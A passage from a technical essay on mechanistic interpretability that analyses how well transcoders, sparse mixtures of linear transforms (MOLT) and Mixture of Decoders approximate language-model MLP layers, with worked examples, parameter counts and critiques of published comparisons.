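The failures, however, are mostly large changes in the output feature. Appendix B describes a cluster of about 2.5 percent of pairs in which the slope is near zero but the output feature changes a lot. In most of these pairs, the input feature was just above a point where the output feature jumps, and lowering the input feature by 1 made the output feature drop to zero.

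Suppose only 5 percent of all pairs had a large change. If most of the 2.3 percent of pairs where the slope failed were among them, it would miss nearly half of the changes that matter. The real proportion could be much lower, but we can't rule this case out from the overall score.

In Appendix B, Farnik and colleagues also test more directly whether the relationships are straight lines. For 10,000 pairs, they varied the input feature from 0 to at least 5 and plotted the resulting curve. They classified 88 percent of the curves as linear, 10 percent as flat up to a threshold and linear above it, and 2 percent as other shapes, most of which were still close to straight. This is stronger evidence than a match at a single point, but a flat line also counts as linear, so pairs with almost no connection again count as successes.

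### A function can be linear in each input and still compute AND

Suppose that every one of these relationships were perfectly linear. Would the layer then be linear? A single ReLU neuron with two inputs shows that it need not be:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The function ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND when a and b are each 0 or 1, since it outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. But if b is fixed at 0 or 1, the output is a straight line as a goes from 0 to 1. It stays at 0 when b is 0 and equals a when b is 1. The same holds for b when a is fixed at 0 or 1.

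The table compares it with the affine maps one would get at two of the corners (for the corner where both inputs are 0, the map is zero everywhere):

| a | b | f(a, b) | Map from (1, 1): a + b − 1 | Map from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each map gives the correct output at three corners and the wrong output at the fourth, where both inputs have changed. Starting from (1, 1), lowering a by 1 lowers the output by 1, as its slope predicts, and the same is true of b. A test that changes one input at a time would therefore show no error. But if both inputs fall by 1, the slopes predict a drop of 2 and the output drops by only 1.

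A thorough test could still detect that this neuron is nonlinear, because at b = 0.5 it computes ReLU(a − 0.5), which bends in the middle of the interval. SAE features take many values besides 0 and 1, so some of the threshold-shaped curves in Appendix B may come from neurons of this kind. But the product ab also computes AND, and it is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so no test that varies one input at a time can distinguish it from a linear function. This matters for current models because a strongly active SwiGLU neuron is close to a product. Farnik and colleagues' implementation covers only older, GPT-2-style layers, though they expect extending it to gated layers to be fairly easy.

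To detect an interaction, one can change two inputs separately and then together, and compute

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This is zero for every affine function and 1 for AND. With 32 active features, each token has 496 pairs to test, which is feasible for a sample of tokens. Testing every combination of features would take more than four billion runs per token.

Farnik and colleagues' data offer an indirect way to look for interactions. If the layer were linear, the slope between two given features would be the same on every token where both are active. The AND neuron's slope in a, by contrast, is 0 when b is 0 and 1 when b is 1. These are the medians over pairs of features:

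| Model and layer | Size of the slope | Standard deviation across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 |

A typical slope varies from token to token by a quarter to two-fifths of its size. These figures are rough because the median pair occurred only two to six times in the sample. Most of the curves are straight in their own input, so much of this variation probably comes from the other features. The layer seems close to linear in each feature on a given token, but the slopes depend on the context.

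### Why this map and not another

The map a + b − 1 describes the AND neuron exactly near (1, 1), but it doesn't show that the neuron would shut off if a + b fell below 1. At (0, 0) the map is zero, so an explanation there would leave the neuron out. Understanding either case requires knowing the rule that opens and closes the gate, which a linear map at one input doesn't include.

The omission can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues trace predictions with attribution graphs, which show how transcoder features affect one another on a given prompt with the attention weights held fixed. In one of their examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but unhelpful. Models usually make such predictions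 by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. That search determines the attention weights, so a graph that holds them fixed doesn't show it.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but it doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

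A graph that shows only active features also leaves out features that matter because they are off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar name, the reason may be that something kept the "can't answer" features off. Comparing a prompt that has a known name with one that has an invented name can reveal these features, because they are active in one of the two.

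A layer's linear map can also fail under large interventions. Crossing a few nearby region boundaries hardly changes the map, but changing many gates, or a few important ones, can make it inaccurate, as in the jumps that Farnik and colleagues found.

### The case for using such maps on a single prompt

Frozen maps can still be useful because many questions are about what happened on one prompt. For example, after a model completes a made-up acronym, we may want to know which words contributed to the answer and by how much. Answering that requires dividing up an existing output, and a linear map does this in a well-defined way because its contributions add up.

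Attribution graphs are built for this purpose. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and fix both the attention weights and the normalization divisors. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the added error terms. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. The features keep their thresholds, so an intervention can still switch them on or off, unlike in Golden's method.

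Frozen maps can also predict the effects of some large interventions better than derivatives do. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace a component's activations with those from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. Because this is slow for large models, they often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared ordinary gradients with gradients computed with gates, attention weights and normalization divisors held fixed.

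Their 100 pairs of prompts described one person giving something to another, with the two names swapped. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for the frozen version. They attribute the weakness of ordinary gradients to noise in deep networks. Freezing may also help because a frozen gate gives an average slope, which suits large changes better than the slope at one point. The improvement held across eight models, but they tested only one task.

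The estimates still depend on the prompt at which we freeze the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* restores activations from an intact prompt during a run on a corrupted one, so it computes gradients at the corrupted prompt. For the AND neuron, each input appears to be responsible for the whole output if we start from (1, 1), but neither appears to matter if we start from (0, 0).

Some evidence suggests that linear approximations within one context improve as models grow. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) uses a linear system of only 32 dimensions to approximate how GPT-2 Large processes a text from layer to layer. On tasks such as detecting toxicity and irony, this system almost perfectly reproduced how strongly the final output shifts when one adds a vector at each layer. With the linear system's size held fixed, the agreement improved steadily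 as the language model grew. The shifts measured on these tasks are only a small part of what the model computes.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs' predictions on the original model. When they switched off one feature, the graph's estimate of its influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model, which kept attention weights and normalization divisors fixed. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the fixed normalization divisors.

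## Replacing an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms

When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how their transcoders broke down addition, they found "lookup table" features that each represented one specific sum of last digits, such as 6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10). This description is accurate but inefficient, because each pair of digits needs its own feature. It also doesn't show what the sums have in common. The team expected that describing everything a large model computes this way would take an astronomical number of features. In July 2025 they proposed a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), which builds the replacement layer from larger pieces.

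### Addition as a lookup table and as a rotation

Lindsey and colleagues had reason to think that addition has more structure than a lookup table. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations of the vectors do the arithmetic. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds using features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the same mechanism to add months. Asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

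A simplified case shows how a linear map could help. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, with digit a at 36a degrees, then adding 6 means turning by 216 degrees, whatever the other digit is. For example, 9 sits at 324 degrees, and turning it by 216 gives 540, the same angle as 180, which is the position of 5. Rotation in a plane is a linear map of rank 2, so a single rank-2 map gives the last digit of every sum from 6 + 0 to 6 + 9.

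The layer also needs a gate that opens only when the first digit is 6. The inner product between the first digit's position and the position of 6 is 1 for a 6 and at most 0.81 for any other digit, so a threshold of 0.9 is enough. Ten gated rotations cover all 100 ordered pairs of digits, while a lookup table needs 100 features. If the model also has circles for periods 5 and 2, the map for adding 6 can rotate them all at once, with a total rank of 5. This assumes that the input stores the two digits along separate directions, so that the map can act on only one of them.

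Lookup tables may not be typical of transcoders, though. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Building on this, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied three open transcoders and found that the features that mattered for addition were near-copies of those neurons, with similar weights and similar responses to the two numbers being added. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. How badly a transcoder fragments addition may therefore depend on the model and on how the transcoder is trained.

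### The formula and the penalty

A MOLT computes

M(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

Each term of the sum is one transform. The vector eₜ and the threshold bₜ determine when it is active, and the nonlinear function φ produces its gate. The matrix Vₜ maps the input to r numbers and Uₜ uses them to weight r output directions, so UₜVₜ has rank at most r. As with a transcoder, training pushes the output toward that of the original MLP layer while keeping most gates at zero.

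A transcoder feature always writes along the same direction, so people can treat it both as a step in the computation and as something the model represents. Because a transform has no fixed output direction, Lindsey and colleagues regard it as purely computational and intend it to be used with SAEs, which supply the features that transforms connect.

The sparsity penalty applies to this quantity for each transform:

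φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) · ‖UₜVₜ‖

Here ‖UₜVₜ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Without this factor, training could greatly reduce the penalty without changing the output by making a gate 100 times smaller and its matrix 100 times larger. The penalty can sum these products directly (an L1 penalty) or first pass each one through a tanh function, which levels off for large values.

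The L1 penalty only weakly discourages high-rank transforms. Suppose 16 rank-1 maps are orthogonal when flattened into vectors, have norm 1, and are all active with a gate of 1. As separate transforms, they incur a penalty of 16. If they share one gate and form a single rank-16 transform, its norm is √16, so the penalty is 4. The penalty therefore favors merging parts that are usually active together, but the merged transform causes errors on inputs where only some of those parts should be active.

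Oldfield and colleagues had independently proposed a closely related design, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which applies full-rank linear experts to nonlinear hidden units.

### How many transforms equal ten million features

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing transforms of different ranks, from 32 to 512. For the same total number of parameters, the mixture did better than transforms that all had the same rank. They kept the mixture's proportions the same in every run, changing only the scale, N, and had not fully explored other allocations.

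We can match the number of transforms to a transcoder's size by counting parameters. If the layer's input and output each have d entries, a transcoder feature has about 2d parameters, half for reading the input and half for writing the output. A transform of rank r has 2dr parameters in its two matrices and another d in eₜ. For N = 1, the allocation has 31 transforms with a combined rank of 2,560. Together they have 5,151d parameters, about as many as 2,576 transcoder features.

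Their largest transcoders had approximately 10 million features. A MOLT with the same number of parameters has N ≈ 3,900, or about 120,000 transforms. The smallest runs used 1,024 times less compute. Since each fourfold increase in compute doubled both the parameters and the training steps, the smallest runs had 32 times fewer parameters, equivalent to about 310,000 features. The table gives the approximate numbers of transforms:

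| Rank | Transforms in the allocation | Matching 10 million features | Matching 310,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | N | 3,900 | 120 |
| 256 | 2N | 7,800 | 240 |
| 128 | 4N | 15,500 | 490 |
| 64 | 8N | 31,100 | 970 |
| 32 | 16N | 62,100 | 1,940 |
| Total | 31N | 120,000 | 3,800 |

The transforms in each row have the same combined rank, so the few large transforms have as many parameters in their matrices as the many small ones. The average rank of a transform is about 83. Even the smallest MOLT has as many parameters as an MLP layer with the same d and about 310,000 neurons, while GPT-2's layers have 3,072 neurons.

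### What a MOLT can represent depends on the gate

The analysis from here to the results follows from Lindsey and colleagues' formula and the formulas for ReLU and SwiGLU layers, but it is not in their post. The analysis depends on φ, so we consider three possible gates in turn.

Suppose first that φ is an on-off gate, equal to 1 when eₜ·x exceeds bₜ and 0 otherwise. M(x) is then linear for any fixed set of open gates. If we also add a constant vector cₜ to each transform, which the formula above lacks, M(x) becomes piecewise affine and can copy a ReLU layer exactly. This takes one rank-1 transform per neuron, with the neuron's input weights as both eₜ and Vₜ and its output weights as Uₜ.

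The constants are necessary. In the earlier three-neuron example, neuron 3's matrix has rows (−1, −1) and (3, 3). At the boundary point (1, 1), this matrix gives (−2, 6), but the neuron's true contribution is zero. Adding the constant (2, −6) makes the output zero everywhere on the boundary.

On its own, a transform with an on-off gate avoids such a jump only if it contributes zero everywhere on its boundary. Its matrix must then send every direction within the boundary to zero, which leaves only one direction it can respond to, so its rank is at most 1. A transform of rank 32 or more therefore makes the output jump at its boundary unless another transform cancels the jump. A ReLU layer's output never jumps, so such a transform can be accurate only if few real inputs lie near its boundary or the jump there is small.

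With a ReLU as φ, the jumps disappear because the gate starts from zero. But an active transform now multiplies one linear function of the input, eₜ·x − bₜ, by others, the entries of UₜVₜx. With the gate ReLU(x₁) and a map that returns x₂, the output is x₁x₂ whenever x₁ is positive. Each active term is quadratic in x, and its Jacobian is

(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜ + (UₜVₜx) eₜᵀ

The second part has rank 1 and comes from the change in the gate. A MOLT of this kind isn't a piecewise-affine function, even though its name refers to linear transforms. It can imitate an on-off gate with two transforms that have opposite matrices, since ReLU(kz + ½) − ReLU(kz − ½) rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval if k is large. However, both transforms would usually be active and their large outputs would nearly cancel, which the penalty discourages.

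The quadratic terms may be an advantage for current models. A MOLT is exactly a SwiGLU layer, with one transform per neuron, if φ is Swish, every bₜ is zero, and every transform has rank 1. With the same φ and bₜ, a higher-rank transform corresponds to several SwiGLU neurons that share one gate direction, though this does not show whether a trained layer has such neurons.

### Few transforms suffice when neurons switch on in groups

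Copying each neuron into its own transform gives an exact MOLT, but not a sparse one, because it has as many active transforms as active neurons. A MOLT describes the layer more simply only if one transform can replace many neurons, which is possible if neurons switch on in groups.

Suppose a ReLU layer has 12 neurons in three groups of four, and on every input it receives, the neurons in a group are either all on or all off. The layer has 2³ = 8 activation patterns, but three transforms are enough to replace it, one per group. Each transform's matrix is the sum of the four neurons' rank-1 matrices. Any neuron in the group can supply the gate, because all four switch together.

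Now let the 12 neurons switch independently, so that all 2¹² = 4,096 patterns occur. Here 12 transforms of rank 1 are enough, again far fewer than the number of patterns. The savings in the grouped case are in the number of transforms and in L0:

| | Three groups of four | Twelve independent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 8 | 4,096 |
| Transforms needed | 3 | 12 |
| Rank of each transform | up to 4 | 1 |
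| Average L0 if each gate is open half the time | 1.5 | 6 |

If the neurons' rank-1 matrices are linearly independent, a MOLT needs at least 12 transforms to reproduce the independent layer's matrix A(x) on every input. Every matrix the MOLT can produce is a sum of the same K fixed matrices, weighted by its K gates, while the layer's 4,096 patterns produce matrices that span 12 dimensions. In the grouped case, the layer's matrices span only three dimensions.

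The grouping has to come from the data. If four neurons switched on and off together on every possible input, they would share the same boundary, so their input weights would all be multiples of one vector. Their combined matrix would then have rank 1, and a single neuron with suitable output weights could replace all four. A group that needs a higher-rank transform consists of neurons whose input weights point in different directions but which switch together on the inputs that occur.

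For example, suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x₁), another computes ReLU(x₂), and x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data. A transform with the gate x₁ > 0 and a rank-2 matrix matches both neurons exactly on the data. But at (1, −0.5), which never occurs in the data, the second neuron outputs 0 and the transform gives −0.5. So a MOLT can match a layer on ordinary text and still give wrong outputs when researchers intervene to produce unusual activations.

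In general, a few transforms suffice if the diagonal matrix of gates is close to a sparse sum of fixed patterns:

D(x) ≈ Σₜ gₜ(x) Pₜ

Each Pₜ is a fixed diagonal matrix that lists the neurons in one group, and few of the gates gₜ(x) are nonzero on any input. Substituting this into A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ gives

A(x) ≈ Σₜ gₜ(x) W₂PₜW₁

This is a MOLT whose transforms are W₂PₜW₁, each with rank at most the number of neurons in its group. Each gate must also be simple, meaning that it predicts its group's state by comparing one weighted sum of the input with a threshold.

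If only a few neurons in the active groups are off, the MOLT's matrix is still close to the true one. Suppose two groups of four are active but one of the eight neurons is off, and the neurons' matrices are perpendicular and have equal norms. The cosine between the MOLT's matrix and the true one is 7/√56, or about 0.94. If groups overlap, the MOLT needs further transforms to subtract the neurons it counts twice.

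Published evidence on whether neurons group in this way is limited. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* found related neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, but nothing comparable in the middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues ran their main experiment on a middle layer, although of a different and much larger model. Low reconstruction error in a MOLT is at best indirect evidence of grouping, because a MOLT with enough parameters could approximate the layer's outputs in other ways.

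### Lower error than transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the same number of parameters and training steps at each scale. At any given L0, the MOLTs had much lower mean squared error. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. By the parameter count above, those MOLTs had about 3,800 transforms, while the transcoders had 10 million features and trained for 32 times as many steps.

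The factor of 1,024 is partly a result of the transcoders' weak returns to scale. Their error had almost stopped falling at the largest sizes, so even a large increase in compute would do little to close the gap with the MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues say the flattening might simply reflect poor tuning. The MOLTs' error was still falling at the largest scale.

Lindsey and colleagues present the whole project as preliminary, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published results from a trained MOLT as of December 2026. *Crosslayer Transcoder*, by Goreg12345, provides open-source code for training MOLTs and other replacement layers, but its description gives no results for MOLTs. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the post's measure of Jacobian similarity to transcoders for open models.

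### Why a transcoder's Jacobian has low rank

A MOLT could have low error on ordinary text and still respond differently from the original layer when the input changes. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues computed the cosine between the replacement's Jacobian and the original layer's on each input, then averaged over inputs. They used the 18-layer model from Ameisen and colleagues' circuit-tracing work, not Haiku.

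At the same L0, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders. Transcoders also got worse as they grew, while MOLTs stayed more stable. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the MOLTs' advantage to rank.

Each active transcoder feature adds a rank-1 term to the Jacobian, so the Jacobian's rank is at most the number of active features. If 40 features are active, the transcoder predicts that a small change in the input perpendicular to their 40 encoder vectors will not change the output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) notes that a ReLU layer's Jacobian is also a sum of rank-1 terms. In a dense layer, however, hundreds or thousands of neurons contribute to that sum. In a MOLT, a single active transform can add a term of rank 512.

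The effect of the rank limit depends on the original Jacobian's singular values, which are the strengths of its rank-1 terms. If a Jacobian has 768 equal singular values, its cosine similarity with its best rank-40 approximation is √(40/768), or 0.23. If the k-th singular value is instead proportional to 1/k, the cosine is 0.99 and the limit hardly matters. These are upper bounds for a transcoder, because it has to build its Jacobian from a fixed set of features and can't use the best approximation for each input.

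Rank also can't explain why the transcoders got worse with scale, because at a fixed L0, a transcoder with 10 million features has the same rank limit as one with 10,000. The larger transcoders may have done worse because they have room for more specialized features that match the layer's outputs on particular inputs without matching its mechanism.

A perfect match to the original Jacobian may not be the goal, because Olah expects superposition to blur it. If the model spreads one feature over 10 neurons, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other features that those neurons help represent. The small ones are side effects that a good explanation can leave out. A rank-512 transform can reproduce them, so some of a MOLT's advantage could come from matching parts of the Jacobian that don't matter. But the cosine gives most weight to the largest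 singular values, so this could explain much of the advantage only if there are very many small ones.

### A simpler way around the rank limit

Six months before the MOLT post, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had pointed out that sparse activations force a transcoder to use low-rank maps. Their remedy was the skip transcoder, which adds one linear map that is always on:

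S(x) = D·TopK(Ex + c) + Kx + d

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. K is a full matrix, so the Jacobian can now have full rank at any L0.

Paulo and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160m with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. Replacing an MLP layer with the plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23 percent, while the skip transcoder raised it by 0.73 percent. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46 and 0.59 percent. The skip transcoder's features were at least as interpretable as the plain transcoder's, by automated scores. The matrix K added 768² parameters, as many as 384 features have, which made the transcoder only about 1.2 percent larger.

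A single ungated map can therefore capture a good part of what plain transcoders miss. This fits the earlier calculation for an idealized ReLU layer, in which half of the linear map's squared size is the same for every input. It also makes plain transcoders a weak baseline for MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues discuss skip transcoders as related work, but they report error and Jacobian comparisons only with plain transcoders. Showing that many gated maps of high rank are useful would require comparing a MOLT with a skip transcoder, which already has one ungated map.

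### What equal L0 leaves unequal

L0 counts an active transform as one unit even if its rank is 512, the same as an active transcoder feature of rank 1. At an L0 of 50, a transcoder's active features have a combined rank of at most 50, while 50 active transforms have a combined rank of at least 1,600 under the rank allocation that Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku. If transforms of every rank were active equally often, the combined rank would be about 4,100, and the true figure is probably higher because higher-rank transforms tend to be active more often. In a layer as wide as GPT-2's, even 1,600 is enough to give the Jacobian its full rank of 768.

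Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of parameters. This is the right comparison for their original complaint, that transcoders would need far too many parameters to cover a large model, but it doesn't control for how many parameters are used on each token. Two replacements with the same total number of parameters and the same L0 can differ by a factor of about 83 in the number they use per token.

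Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on what L0 is meant to measure. If it measures how many things a person has to understand, an "add 6" transform should count as one, because a single rule covers everything it does, but a transform that combines 512 unrelated operations should count as more than one. The formula allows both kinds of transform, and the penalty favors merging operations whether or not they are related.

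One could also compare the two designs by active rank, the combined rank of everything active on a token. A MOLT with two active transforms of average rank would then be compared with a transcoder with about 165 active features instead of two. In some ways this puts the MOLT at a disadvantage, because the transcoder can switch its 165 features separately, while the MOLT has only two gates. If the MOLT still had lower error, that would be good evidence that parts of the original layer switch in groups. If it didn't, its published advantage at equal L0 would mostly reflect the higher rank of each transform.

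Such a comparison should use an effective measure of rank, such as the stable rank, because a transform with a maximum rank of 512 may use far fewer directions.

### When a transform is active is easier to read than what it does

To understand a transform, one needs to know when it is active and what it then does to its input. Working out when it is active is about as easy as for a transcoder feature. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts that activate each transform and found that, as with transcoder features, the conditions were tied to particular tokens in early layers and were more abstract in middle and later layers. This held for high-rank transforms too, one of which was active on periods and another on text in Spanish.

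The second is much harder. Their first approach was to train SAEs on the residual stream just before and just after the MOLT layer. For a source feature that writes along the direction d and a target feature that reads with the vector e, the strength of the connection through transform t is

eᵀUₜVₜd

They looked for the pairs with the strongest connections but found the results hard to interpret, presumably because of interference. In superposition, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so unrelated features end up connected. Some of these connections are strong but rarely matter, because the two features almost never occur in the same context.

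Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because they include only features active on a particular prompt. In such a graph, the label on an edge between two features shows which MOLT transform carried the influence from one to the other. Lindsey and colleagues report that some transforms perform interpretable computations in these graphs.

Others were less helpful. Many edges ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one graph, a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. That label adds nothing, since the source feature is already labeled "France". A "capital of" transform, which would also map Japan to Tokyo, would explain the step. The graphs are also harder to work with than those built from transcoders alone.

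Transforms might describe concepts too rare to have SAE features of their own. Lindsey and colleagues note that an SAE's reconstruction error can be rewritten as a sum of terms, each from one feature and one transform in the previous layer. With 10,000 features and 100 transforms, there are a million such pairs, so a common feature and a common transform could together represent a concept that appears only a few times in the training data. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet tried this.

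So MOLTs do well on the gates but only partly meet the condition that people can understand the pieces. The high-rank matrices, which distinguish MOLTs from transcoders, are the least understood part.

### Whether the transforms are parts of the original layer

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise a more general objection to both transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms. These replacements have a different functional form from the original network, so they are hard to relate to its weights. That makes it difficult to edit the weights predictably or to know whether an explanation will hold on a different kind of text. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the original weight matrices into rank-1 pieces that, together with a small remainder, add up to the original weights. They train the pieces so that removing any combination of those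 that seem unnecessary on an input leaves the output unchanged.

On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they report a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieve. They name only transcoders as alternatives in these comparisons, so the results don't show how a MOLT would have done.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every MOLT. A MOLT that copies a ReLU layer neuron by neuron has the same form as the original. If the neurons switch on and off in groups, each transform is W₂PₜW₁, a sum of the original neurons' rank-1 matrices. A trained MOLT might instead have learned matrices that produce similar outputs but are largely unrelated to those neurons.

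One could check this directly by finding the weighted sum of the neurons' matrices that comes closest to each trained transform. A layer of GPT-2's size has 3,072 such matrices, while a 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, so only about 0.5 percent of a random matrix's squared norm would lie in the space that the neurons' matrices span. If most of the trained transforms' squared norm lay in that space, this would be strong evidence that they are made of the layer's own neurons' matrices, and the weights would show which neurons belong to each group.

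## Mixture of Decoders: linear experts on nonlinear hidden units

A MOLT limits the rank of its transforms because separate full-rank matrices would take too many parameters. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which Oldfield and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses full-rank experts but keeps the parameter count down by having them share most of their parameters. A MOLT transform multiplies the layer's input x, while an MxD expert multiplies a vector of hidden units that is already a nonlinear function of x. This limits what we can infer about the original layer from MxD's good results.

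### From trillions of parameters to millions

An MxD first computes H hidden units, z = φ(Ex), as an ordinary MLP layer does. H is the same as in the original layer, and nothing forces the hidden units to be sparse. Separately, each of N experts gets a score rₙ·x from its own weights rₙ. The K highest scores, if positive, become the coefficients aₙ, and all other coefficients are zero. The output is

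y = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀz

where Wₙ, the matrix of expert n, has H rows and one column for each of the O output coordinates. For models with gated layers, z is the SwiGLU product Swish(Gx) ⊙ (Ux), and the rest stays the same.

Storing N separate matrices takes N·H·O numbers. For a layer of Llama 3.2 3B with 86,015 experts, that is 2.16 trillion, hundreds of times the size of the whole language model. Oldfield and colleagues instead train one H-by-O matrix D (unrelated to the gate matrix D(x) of earlier sections) and one vector cₙ with O entries per expert, and they set

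Wₙ = D·diag(cₙ)

Expert n then multiplies each column of D by one entry of cₙ, so Wₙᵀz = cₙ ⊙ (Dᵀz). The factor Dᵀz is the same for every expert and comes out of the sum:

y = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dᵀz) = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

Here C is the matrix whose rows are the vectors cₙ. The experts' matrices can now be stored with only O·(N + H) numbers, or 289 million for the Llama layer. The encoder and the gates bring the total to 604 million, still eight times the size of the original MLP layer.

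Suppose a layer has two outputs and three hidden units. Let the rows of D be (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and let z = (3, 1, 1), so Dᵀz = (4, 3). Two experts are active, with vectors (1, 1) and (2, −1) and coefficients 1 and 0.5. They contribute (4, 3) and 0.5·(8, −3) = (4, −1.5), for a total of (8, 1.5). The short formula gives the same result, since Cᵀa = (2, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) ⊙ (4, 3) = (8, 1.5).

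### Full rank, but little freedom

Each expert has the same rank as D if cₙ has no zero entries, because diag(cₙ) is then invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank. In the example, the second expert's matrix has rows (2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, −1), so its rank is 2, like that of D. If that expert's vector were (2, 0), the second column would be zero and the rank would drop to 1. In trained MxDs, Oldfield and colleagues found an average rank of 99 percent of the maximum.

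A single MxD expert can therefore reach every output direction, which a transcoder with 32 active features can't. But two experts can differ only in how strongly they scale each output coordinate. Column j of D sets the relative weights of the hidden units in output coordinate j, whichever experts are active. The 86,015 expert matrices in the Llama layer have 25 million entries each, but all lie in a 3,072-dimensional space.

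This rules out some of what a MOLT can do. In the addition example, one transform can add 6 and another can add 7 by rotating a digit's position through different angles. Two MxD experts can't do this by scaling the same pair of outputs, because the two rotations combine the input coordinates in different proportions. The hidden units would have to compute those different combinations.

### Linear in the hidden units, not in the input

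If we hold an MxD's coefficients fixed, its output is linear in the hidden units z but still nonlinear in the input x. For example, with one GELU hidden unit and one expert that passes the unit's value on unchanged, the output is 0.84 at x = 1 and 1.95 at x = 2. If the map were linear in x, the output at x = 2 would be 1.68.

MxD therefore supports what we could call gated linear decoding, in which a sparse set of experts determines how the hidden units are mapped to an output. It doesn't show that the layer is a gated linear map of its input. Every MLP layer is already linear in its hidden units without experts, because the single matrix W₂ maps them to the output.

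The original layer is itself an MxD with one expert. Its encoder is the original encoder, D is the transpose of W₂, and the expert has a vector of ones and a coefficient that is always 1 (which requires a bias in the gate). This MxD reproduces the layer with zero error. Oldfield and colleagues train their MxDs from scratch, but the design allows this solution, so low error alone is no evidence that the layer divides into many specialized parts.

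In the experiments in the paper's Appendix B.6, the experts evidently couldn't make up for the wrong nonlinearity in the hidden units. In models whose own layers use GELU, MxDs with GELU hidden units had as little as half the error of those with ReLU. For Llama, plain GELU or ReLU hidden units gave almost ten times the error of units with the original Swish gating.

The appendix doesn't include a purely linear encoder, z = Ex. This would be the most useful test for the question here, because the MxD would then compute diag(Cᵀa)DᵀEx, a true gated linear map of the input. Its error would probably be higher, given how much the choice among nonlinear encoders mattered, but how much higher is unknown.

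### Results in four language models

Oldfield and colleagues trained replacements for MLP layers in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 480 million tokens of web text. They trained 108 layers in all, including transcoder and skip transcoder baselines. Each expert has as many parameters as a transcoder feature, with one vector for the gate and one for the output. At the same total parameter count, the Llama transcoder had 98,304 features and the MxD had 86,015 experts, because the MxD also needs parameters for the shared encoder and D.

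They then put each replacement into its language model and measured the loss on next-token prediction. The MxDs had lower loss than both baselines at every K, and their loss hardly changed with K. At the smallest K, their reconstruction error was up to ten times lower than that of transcoders. The MxDs also preserved the models' generated text better. In seven of the eight published examples from Pythia-410m, the model with an MxD began its continuation exactly as the original model did, compared with three of the eight for the transcoder.

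But for the MxD, K counts only the experts. At K = 32, the Llama transcoder uses 32 features, while the MxD uses 32 experts plus a dense layer of 8,192 hidden units, as many as in the original MLP. If the MxD's performance comes mostly from that dense layer, we would expect its loss to depend little on K, as it did.

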